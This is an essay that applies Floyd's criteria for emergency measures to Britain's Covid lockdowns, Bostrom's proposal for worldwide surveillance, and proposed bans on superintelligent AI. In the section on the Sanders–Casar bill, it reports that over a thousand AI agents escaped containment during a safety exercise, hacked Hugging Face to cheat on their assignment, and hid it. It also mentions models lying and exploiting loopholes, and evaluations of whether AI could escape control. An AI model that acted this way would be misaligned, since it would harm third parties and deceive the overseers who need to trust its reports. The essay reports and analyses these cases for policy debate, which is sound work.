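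School closures are harder to justify than stay-at-home orders. Children were in little danger from the virus, so closing schools made sense mainly as a way to protect older people. In March 2020 nobody knew how readily children spread the virus, and Britain had planned mostly for influenza, which spreads easily among them. But Australia's federal government, with much the same evidence, insisted that schools stay open because it thought closures would do too much harm to children and workers. The British governments had not properly examined the effects on children. Their first closures can be excused as a short precaution if there was a reasonable chance that children were spreading the virus widely. When they closed schools again in January 2021, they knew much more about the harm, and the least-harm criterion required them to show that other restrictions would not have been enough.

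Closing a border works best before the virus is widespread. Ardern warned that cases would double every five days. At that rate, New Zealand's 102 cases would have passed 100,000 in fifty days. By the end of 2020 the country had recorded 25 deaths, or five per million people, though its economy had shrunk by 12.2 per cent between April and June. New Zealand's closure meets the chance-of-success test, but a British closure in late March would probably have failed it because the virus was already spreading throughout Britain.

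Border closures can also violate rights. In May 2021 Australia briefly made it a crime for its own citizens to come home if they had recently been in India. A government that can quarantine returning travellers has a less harmful way to keep the virus out, so the ban was unjustified even if the wider border closure was justified.

The case for compulsory vaccination depends on whether a vaccine stops people from infecting others. If it mainly protects the recipient, compulsion overrides their autonomy for little benefit to anyone else, apart from relieving pressure on hospitals. Austria made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, when the Omicron variant was infecting many vaccinated people. The government suspended the law in March, before enforcement began, saying that the danger no longer justified the intrusion. On that evidence, a general mandate failed the tests of macro-proportionality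 and chance of success. A mandate limited to care-home staff could have passed if vaccination substantially reduced the risk to residents and too few staff accepted it voluntarily.

Hallett describes the Covid-19 rules as often overly complex and extremely difficult for the British police to enforce. The Coronavirus Act 2020 allowed officials to detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that every one was wrong. A power to detain infectious people can meet the targeting criterion, but these charges did not. Punishing people under a law that does not apply to them also violates their rights.

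Ministers and advisers broke some of the rules themselves, which suggests that some of those who made the rules did not think every restriction was necessary. The government may still have had the right intention, since people can sincerely support a rule and exempt themselves from it.

### The way back to ordinary politics

The WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended the declaration on 5 May 2023. Britain returned to ordinary politics sooner. The temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and the last restrictions anywhere in the country ended that May. The virus was still circulating, but vaccination and earlier infections had made it much less deadly for most people. The remaining danger was probably too small to count as existential, so Britain did not end its measures too early. The WHO's declaration helps countries coordinate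 their responses, but it does not authorize a government to confine people or oblige it to keep confining them.

Some ethicists argued during the first wave that a lockdown is fully justified only if the government has a plan for restoring the rights it suspends. In their view, political decisions get their legitimacy from the public debate and established procedures that an emergency interrupts. A government may suspend those procedures to deal with the virus, but it may not use the interruption to make lasting changes, even good ones. If people came to favour a universal basic income during the lockdown, for example, the government would have to introduce it through ordinary politics. They also proposed that a temporary committee, separate from the executive, manage the emergency under outside scrutiny.

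This makes an exit strategy part of the case for starting a lockdown, whereas Floyd judges the start and the end separately. None of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown, so on the stricter view it was defective from its first day. The English regulations did provide a way out, since ministers had to review them every three weeks and they expired after six months. It would have been unreasonable to demand a timetable before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work, but ministers could still have published the conditions for lifting each restriction.

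Legal powers are easier to reverse than their effects. A government can repeal a school closure in a day, but it cannot give pupils back the months they missed. Floyd's requirement of restorative measures applies here, and the government's obligations to those pupils, and to patients who were diagnosed late, last for years after the emergency ends.

In 2020 the WHO had only one level of formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern". When it called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the word had no legal effect. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease between countries, came into force for most states in September 2025 and added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

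- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action involving whole governments and societies.

The first three conditions allow the WHO to act on a high risk, which might have helped in the lost month of February 2020, though the WHO still cannot order a lockdown. These conditions do not require a threat to survival, so a pandemic emergency would be evidence of a just reason in Floyd's sense but would not be enough to establish one.

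### Verdicts on Britain's first lockdown

The following verdicts apply Floyd's criteria to the stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020. They are not her own.

| Criterion | On the evidence of March 2020 | On what is known now |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Met | Met |
| Just referent object | Met | Met |
| Right intention | Met | Met |
| Macro-proportionality | Met, though ministers neglected the harms | Depends on how many deaths compulsion prevented beyond voluntary distancing |
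| Chance of success | Met, because milder measures had started so late | Depends on whether infections were already falling |
| Targeted measures | Met by the order | Met by the order, but not by the wrongful charges |
| Least harm | Met, because there was too little testing to confine only the worst areas | Not fully met, because the "Stay at Home" message discouraged some people from seeking medical help |
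| Respect for human rights | Depended on enforcement | Met by the order, but not by the wrongful charges |
| Timely end | Too early to judge | Met |
| Return to ordinary politics | Too early to judge | Not met in 2020, because restrictions soon returned; met in 2022 |
| Restorative measures | Too early to judge | Depends on whether pupils and patients receive enough help to recover |

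## Worldwide surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Worldwide surveillance would protect people from weapons that may not exist yet, whereas governments imposed lockdowns because of a virus that was already spreading. The best-known argument for such surveillance is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

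Nuclear weapons turned out to be a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would eventually leak, and no government could remove all the glass and batteries from the world. Sooner or later people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

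### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they lost a great deal themselves.

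By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Devastation on this scale would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- In "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
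- In "safe first strike", powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for example because whoever attacks first will survive.
- In "worse global warming", a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and together they cause devastation.
- In "surprising strangelets", well-meaning people cause the disaster by accident, for example with a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

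Surveillance of individuals is mainly a remedy for "easy nukes". It is less necessary against polluters, who do their damage slowly enough for a government to punish them afterwards, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic policing might worsen conflict between states.

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the software detects something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom calculates that at an illustrative cost of about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

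Bostrom claims that if the hypothesis is true, only much stronger policing and global governance could protect civilization from black balls in general. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore gives a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and he does not say whether the system would be desirable overall.

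### Could a few people cause a catastrophe?

Researchers have tested this premise most in biology. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent that kills billions. He thinks civilization would probably last only a few years in such a world. Much of the recent research is about whether AI is bringing that world closer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), though the AI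 group got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not make them obtain materials or combine the steps, so a real plotter would face obstacles the trial left out.

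Bad advice may explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. By their final attempt, only 29 were using the right pieces and the right method, and 12 people succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

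Later assessments of AI models are more worrying than the trial, though they are a company's judgements of its own products. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it judged that a newer model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Expert teams tested Mythos 5.2 in November, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher danger threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

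The number of people who could make a biological weapon is therefore probably growing. None of this research shows that an individual or a team of five could kill a billion people with one.

### Eight million innocent suspects

Suppose that one in ten million of the world's eight billion people, or 800 people, are plotting mass murder. (Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence.) Suppose also that the software in the tags flags every plotter and only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 800 plotters and about eight million innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being a plotter.

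How much harm this does depends on what happens to the people officials suspect. If officials review all the recordings, recognize every plotter and wrongly suspect one in a hundred of the others, they will suspect 800 plotters and 80,000 innocent people. Bostrom predicts, without defending the policy, that the public would support jailing people at the same ratio, a hundred innocent people for every plotter, after a few great cities were destroyed. Floyd's criteria can permit a quarantine, which also confines many harmless people, but only for weeks. Questioning the 80,000 for an hour might be acceptable for the same reason, but imprisoning them for years would not be.

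These figures assume that the software judges each person once. If it made errors at the same rate every day, it would raise nearly three billion false alarms a year. If the errors were random, it would flag about three in ten people at least once that year.

The operators could reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but the software would then miss more plotters. If a single attack could devastate civilization, they would need to catch practically every plotter. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 800, the chance of missing each one would have to be no higher than about one in 7,600. There have been too few real cases to test whether the software was that reliable.

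False alarms have already been a problem in a much smaller system, where a user blocked by mistake lost only a chatbot's answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut its public model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives.

### Guarding against an unknown invention

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns some future invention that nobody can name or date. Since nobody has identified anything that will probably cause the harm, the hypothesis describes a risk, not a threat, and does not provide a just reason for securitization. Emergency measures against such a risk would have no natural limit, as Hobson and Corry warn.

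Bostrom has a good reason for wanting to act earlier. The system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days of publication. A government that waited for a just reason might not have one until it was too late. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby.

Keeping a surveillance system on standby does not avoid the difficulty, because a system that seriously risks harm is already an extraordinary measure. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. That would make abuse less likely, but there would still be no identified threat to justify building the system.

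Macro-proportionality also depends on whether the dangerous invention exists. Suppose that fifty years of tags would reduce the chance of 1.2 billion deaths by one percentage point. That would save 12 million lives on average, or 480 million years of life if each person would have lived another forty years. Eight billion people wearing tags for fifty years is 400 billion years under surveillance. The tags would therefore be worthwhile only if they made a year of life worse by less than 0.12 per cent, which is like losing about ten hours a year. If anyone could already build a bomb from glass and a battery, and the tags reduced the chance of devastation by 90 percentage points, the limit would be about 11 per cent, and many people would accept the tags on those terms.

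Bostrom also says that at $140 a person the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. Under Floyd's criteria this saving cannot help justify the system, because the just cause is preventing mass destruction. Using the recordings to catch shoplifters would also break the targeting rule, though watching everyone does not in itself break it if anyone might be a plotter. A system could pass if it detected only preparations for mass destruction and deleted everything else. The hypothesis supports no wider surveillance, since it concerns only acts that nearly everyone opposes.

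It is harder to see how the surveillance would end. Bostrom allows that it could be temporary, because an affordable defence would remove the vulnerability. A government that introduced tags because of one virus could withdraw them once a vaccine made the virus harmless. But a system that guards against black balls in general has no such end point, since any new invention might be one. Governments could easily renew it for decades, as they have done with some states of emergency, and citizens who wanted to end it would have to organize while the tags monitored them.

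### Screening DNA orders

Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Many biological plots would depend on a DNA synthesis company. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), current AI models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Companies can screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking the customer's identity.

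Screening also produces far fewer false suspects. Suppose all 800 plotters have to order DNA, along with a million legitimate customers. At the same error rate of one in a thousand, a screening system would flag 800 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so more than four in ten of those flagged would be plotters. An innocent customer would usually suffer only a delay.

| Measure | Ordinary politics? | Who could escape it |
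|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Yes, even if a law requires it | Anyone who can make DNA privately or buy it where nobody checks |
| Background checks on staff in high-risk laboratories | Yes | People who work elsewhere |
| Licences for amateur biologists | Yes, unless the penalties are unusually harsh | People who work in secret |
| Limits on what AI models will explain about biology | Yes | Users of models without such limits |
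| Secret monitoring and surprise searches of private laboratories | No | Laboratories unknown to the authorities |
| Tags only for people on a list of suspects | No | Plotters who are not on the list |

Governments and companies have not yet made full use of the ordinary measures. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules on risky research. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Some companies restrict access voluntarily. For example, Anthropic gives biomedical researchers its less restricted model only after they apply and are verified, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

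All five worrying cases in Gounder's account involved scientists, the people laboratory checks and DNA screening are most likely to reach. This may change as machines take over laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments, though he notes that the work does not show that novices could use the laboratory for anything dangerous.

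Nobody has evidence that total surveillance would stop plots that screening would miss, though it might stop some. It could work only if nearly every state took part. Bostrom accepts that even one state's refusal could be intolerable if a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions.

### Who decides which dangers to accept

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticize the surveillance idea as part of a wider argument about existential risk research. They warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. An authoritarian state could take over a system of total surveillance, and whether that danger is acceptable depends on values that people disagree about. Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation on the matter and think a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group of researchers should not settle it for everyone.

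They go too far in saying that Bostrom "argues for the need" for such surveillance, since he offers only a pro tanto reason for it. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also called it his plan, and its author later conceded that the wording was careless. But the danger of a takeover does not depend on how strongly he recommends the system. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under his definition. In the earlier calculation, the tags saved 480 million years of life. If they created a 1 per cent chance of tyranny for the whole fifty years, there would be an expected four billion years of life under tyranny. The entire benefit would disappear if tyranny made life 12 per cent worse.

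The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that a world with cheap weapons of mass destruction might leave no option less harmful than surveillance. DNA screening cannot stop someone who needs only glass, metal and a battery to build a weapon. Refusing surveillance would not preserve a free society either. Bostrom expects people to flee the cities while governments turn to informants, police raids and summary executions, and public deliberation might then favour the tags.

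This reply succeeds against anyone who rejects total surveillance in all circumstances, but it does not justify building the system now, when narrower measures are available and nobody has found such a weapon. Even if someone did find one, a government would have to choose the least intrusive system that worked, perhaps sensors that detect only the bomb's components.

Cremer and Kemp's demand for deliberation also fills a gap in Floyd's theory, which does not require consent. The gap matters here because Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose protection on everyone else in a dire emergency. Legislatures could decide before any emergency what evidence would justify surveillance, who would control it and when it would lapse. This would save some time later without placing anyone under surveillance now.

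### Verdicts on the freedom tags

These verdicts apply Floyd's criteria to the tags and are not her own.

| Criterion | In December 2026 | If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Not met, because nobody has identified such a weapon | Met |
| Just referent object | Met | Met |
| Right intention | Depends on who runs the system | Depends on who runs the system |
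| Macro-proportionality | Not met | Depends on how likely the system is to lead to tyranny |
| Chance of success | Not met, for lack of evidence that tags would work better than narrower measures | Depends on whether nearly every state takes part |
| Targeted measures | Not met, because the tags would also serve ordinary policing | Depends on whether officials use the recordings only to prevent mass destruction |
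| Least harm | Not met, because narrower measures are available | Depends on whether less intrusive sensors would work |
| Respect for human rights | Depends on how officials treat innocent suspects | Depends on how officials treat innocent suspects |
| Timely end | Not met, because another dangerous invention is always possible | Depends on whether someone develops a defence |
| Return to ordinary politics | Depends on whether citizens could still make governments give up the tags | Depends on whether citizens could still make governments give up the tags |
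| Restorative measures | Depends on whether governments delete the recordings and compensate innocent suspects | Depends on whether governments delete the recordings and compensate innocent suspects |

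## A ban on building superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI would be much better than people at every kind of thinking. It does not exist yet, but several companies have said that they intend to build it, whereas the freedom tags would guard against an invention that nobody can yet identify. Campaigners have wanted to stop the companies for years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition. Two recent proposals, a draft international agreement and a bill in the United States Congress, are detailed enough to judge by Floyd's criteria.

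### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's plan for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council.

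The agreement would limit how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

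To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold is so low because a larger hidden cluster could reach the limit of 10^24 operations much faster. As a rough calculation, if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the limit, while 1,600 would take about a week.

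Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and home computers would eventually be enough. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Countries that broke the agreement or stayed outside it could face export controls and sanctions, and possibly more forceful disruption of their AI projects.

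### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

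The bill defines superintelligence as AI that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Building or deploying such a system would be permanently illegal. The bill would also pause work on AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

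Violators of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which commonly means forced dissolution. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

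Critics claim that the bill would make existing AI illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bases this claim on a clause about "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and hacking.

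The wording largely supports the critics. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. One trait is enough, and the Hugging Face agents showed at least two, even if the sponsors could argue that doing a quarter of the work does not amount to automating the process. The sponsors themselves said in September that current models can hack computers and automate research. Since the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, a company that had published evidence of a trait could hardly claim not to have known about it.

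Casar is still right that the bill would not pause all AI, because many specialized systems have none of these traits. Taken literally, though, the ban on possession could apply to a student who has downloaded a chatbot that can deceive people. Under a milder idea in the sponsors' early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models.

### Ordinary and extraordinary clauses

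A law that only forbids building superintelligence doesn't take away anything people now have. Most reasonable people accept laws against making very dangerous things, and Floyd treats even a binding treaty like the Montreal Protocol as ordinary politics. A bare ban therefore does not need a just cause in her sense, and legislators may pass it on weaker evidence, as they may any other safety law. But both proposals go further than a bare ban.

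| Clause | Ordinary politics? |
|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence | Yes |
| Federal charters and approval before release | Yes, as with medicines |
| Pause on training the largest models | Probably, if it is short |
| Registration and inspection of large groups of chips | Probably, as with nuclear materials |
| Prison for possessing AI with one precursor trait | No |
| Ban on a field of research, with intelligence agencies monitoring researchers | No |
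| Forceful disruption of foreign AI projects | No |

A clause imposing a long prison sentence becomes extraordinary when it applies to people who possess software that was legal and in wide use the day before. The length of the sentence alone does not make it extraordinary. Sanders and Casar compare theirs to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which few people oppose.

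### How likely is a catastrophe?

Companies with a stated goal, enormous budgets and rapid progress are much more definite than Bostrom's black balls. It is much less clear that their success would lead to disaster, and unless disaster is probable, they pose only a risk, not a threat.

| Source | Event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
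| AI specialists in the same forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at all tasks | 5% (median); 38% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
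| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Close to certain |

The highest estimate is more than two hundred times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because the survey's estimates are conditional on very capable AI arriving and the tournament's are not. Most of it is real disagreement, which has not narrowed because there is no past case to learn from.

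The superforecasters' figure deserves less weight than it once did, because they underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' models reached it in July of that year. They may still be right about the dangers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They think audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do can keep people in control in the meantime. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. That argument applies equally to low and high estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.38 per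 cent to 20 per cent. The Hugging Face attack weakens their case for ordinary controls, although hacking one company falls far short of disempowering humanity.

Assessments of existing systems are more reassuring than the forecasts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant ways. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards.

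METR's reasoning matters more here than its conclusion. If existing models are safe because they are weak, stronger models will not have that protection, and the companies are trying to build them as fast as they can. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

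The just-reason test therefore gives different results for different clauses. No existing model is known to threaten humanity's survival, so there is no just reason to ban possession of one. Whether there is just reason to stop people building superintelligence depends on how probable the danger must be. Most of the expert estimates meet a threshold of 1 per cent, but a majority of the surveyed researchers put the probability below 10 per cent.

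Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is obviously unacceptable, because governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison is a good argument for regulating AI at least as strictly, but it does not show that 10 per cent is enough to justify emergency measures, because nuclear safety rules are ordinary politics. A better argument is that AI developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Since there may be no warning and the harm would be irreversible, a threshold of a few per cent seems reasonable. The researchers' median is just above that threshold, while the superforecasters' median is below it.

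### The benefits that a ban gives up

Casar himself hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Under macro-proportionality, the loss of such benefits counts as harm, as does the loss of scientific and economic progress.

Suppose that a ban delays advanced AI by ten years. Suppose also that during those years AI would have prevented one in twenty of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, given each person it saved another 20 years of life, and made everyone's life 1 per cent better through science and economic growth. People would then lose 600 million years of life to missed medical progress and the equivalent of 800 million years to lower living standards, or 1.4 billion years in total. If AI would instead have prevented a quarter of all deaths and made life 5 per cent better, the loss would be 7 billion years. If humanity went extinct, eight billion people would lose about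 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total.

| Cost of the ban | Ban is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above (ban halves the risk) | Ban is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above (ban reduces the risk by a tenth) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.4 billion years of life | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| 7 billion years of life | 4.4% | 22% |

The chance of extinction here is the chance that would remain under ordinary regulation. The surveyed researchers' median of 5 per cent would justify the ban in three of the four cases, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify it in none. In the fourth case, where the ban is costly and ineffective, even Bengio's 20 per cent is slightly too low. Governments therefore need to know how much a ban would reduce the risk as well as how large the risk is.

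These figures leave out the value of delay. A ban that only postponed extinction by ten years would give eight billion people ten more years each. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, the expected gain is four billion years of life, which is more than the smaller loss from a ban but less than the larger one.

They also leave out the risk of abuse. Scher and colleagues admit that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They consider the alternative worse, because an obedient superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which at present could be between one and ten people. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away or impossible, the agreement would create a danger of tyranny without removing a greater one.

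The agreement would do less harm than the bill in one respect, because it leaves existing models in use, whereas the bill's precursor clause would immediately remove many of the most useful ones. Scher and colleagues also recommend their halt as protection against mass unemployment, but that is a side benefit and does not count.

A similar point applies to the sponsors' motives. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders has opposed the power of large companies throughout his career, and weakening them is not part of the just cause. But the bill covers every developer and requires the government to seek a worldwide ban, as we would expect if its sponsors were sincerely worried about superintelligence.

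### Ordinary regulation and countries that refuse

The European Union's AI Act is the leading example of ordinary regulation. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not prohibit superintelligence, and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exemption could be a serious gap, because the Hugging Face attack took place during a safety exercise.

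The just cause is to protect people from a catastrophe, and regulation would achieve that if it made powerful systems safe. A ban therefore does not pass the chance-of-success test merely because it is the only policy that aims to prevent superintelligence. But nobody knows how to make such systems safe, so regulators have no method that they could require companies to use. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes, which should be much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

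However, a regulator could refuse to license the training of the largest models unless companies proved that those models would be safe. Nobody could then legally build superintelligence until someone found a way to prove it safe. Such licensing is ordinary politics, and it is close to the charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would probably protect Americans just as well as the precursor clause, without threatening people who possess existing models. The precursor clause therefore fails the chance-of-success test.

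Neither a licence nor a ban would do much if only one country adopted it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who would back a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei, who would favour trying to slow down on similar terms.

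The prospects for a wider agreement looked poor in September 2026. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Earlier that month, every G20 member endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries on bans like the American one, according to Pinsent Masons, but no major government has adopted one.

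Governments could prepare for an agreement without imposing a ban now. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy by the research organization RAND in which the United States would learn to track computing power, develop technology for verifying agreements and write plans for an AI crisis. These steps are ordinary politics, and they would make a later ban more likely to work.

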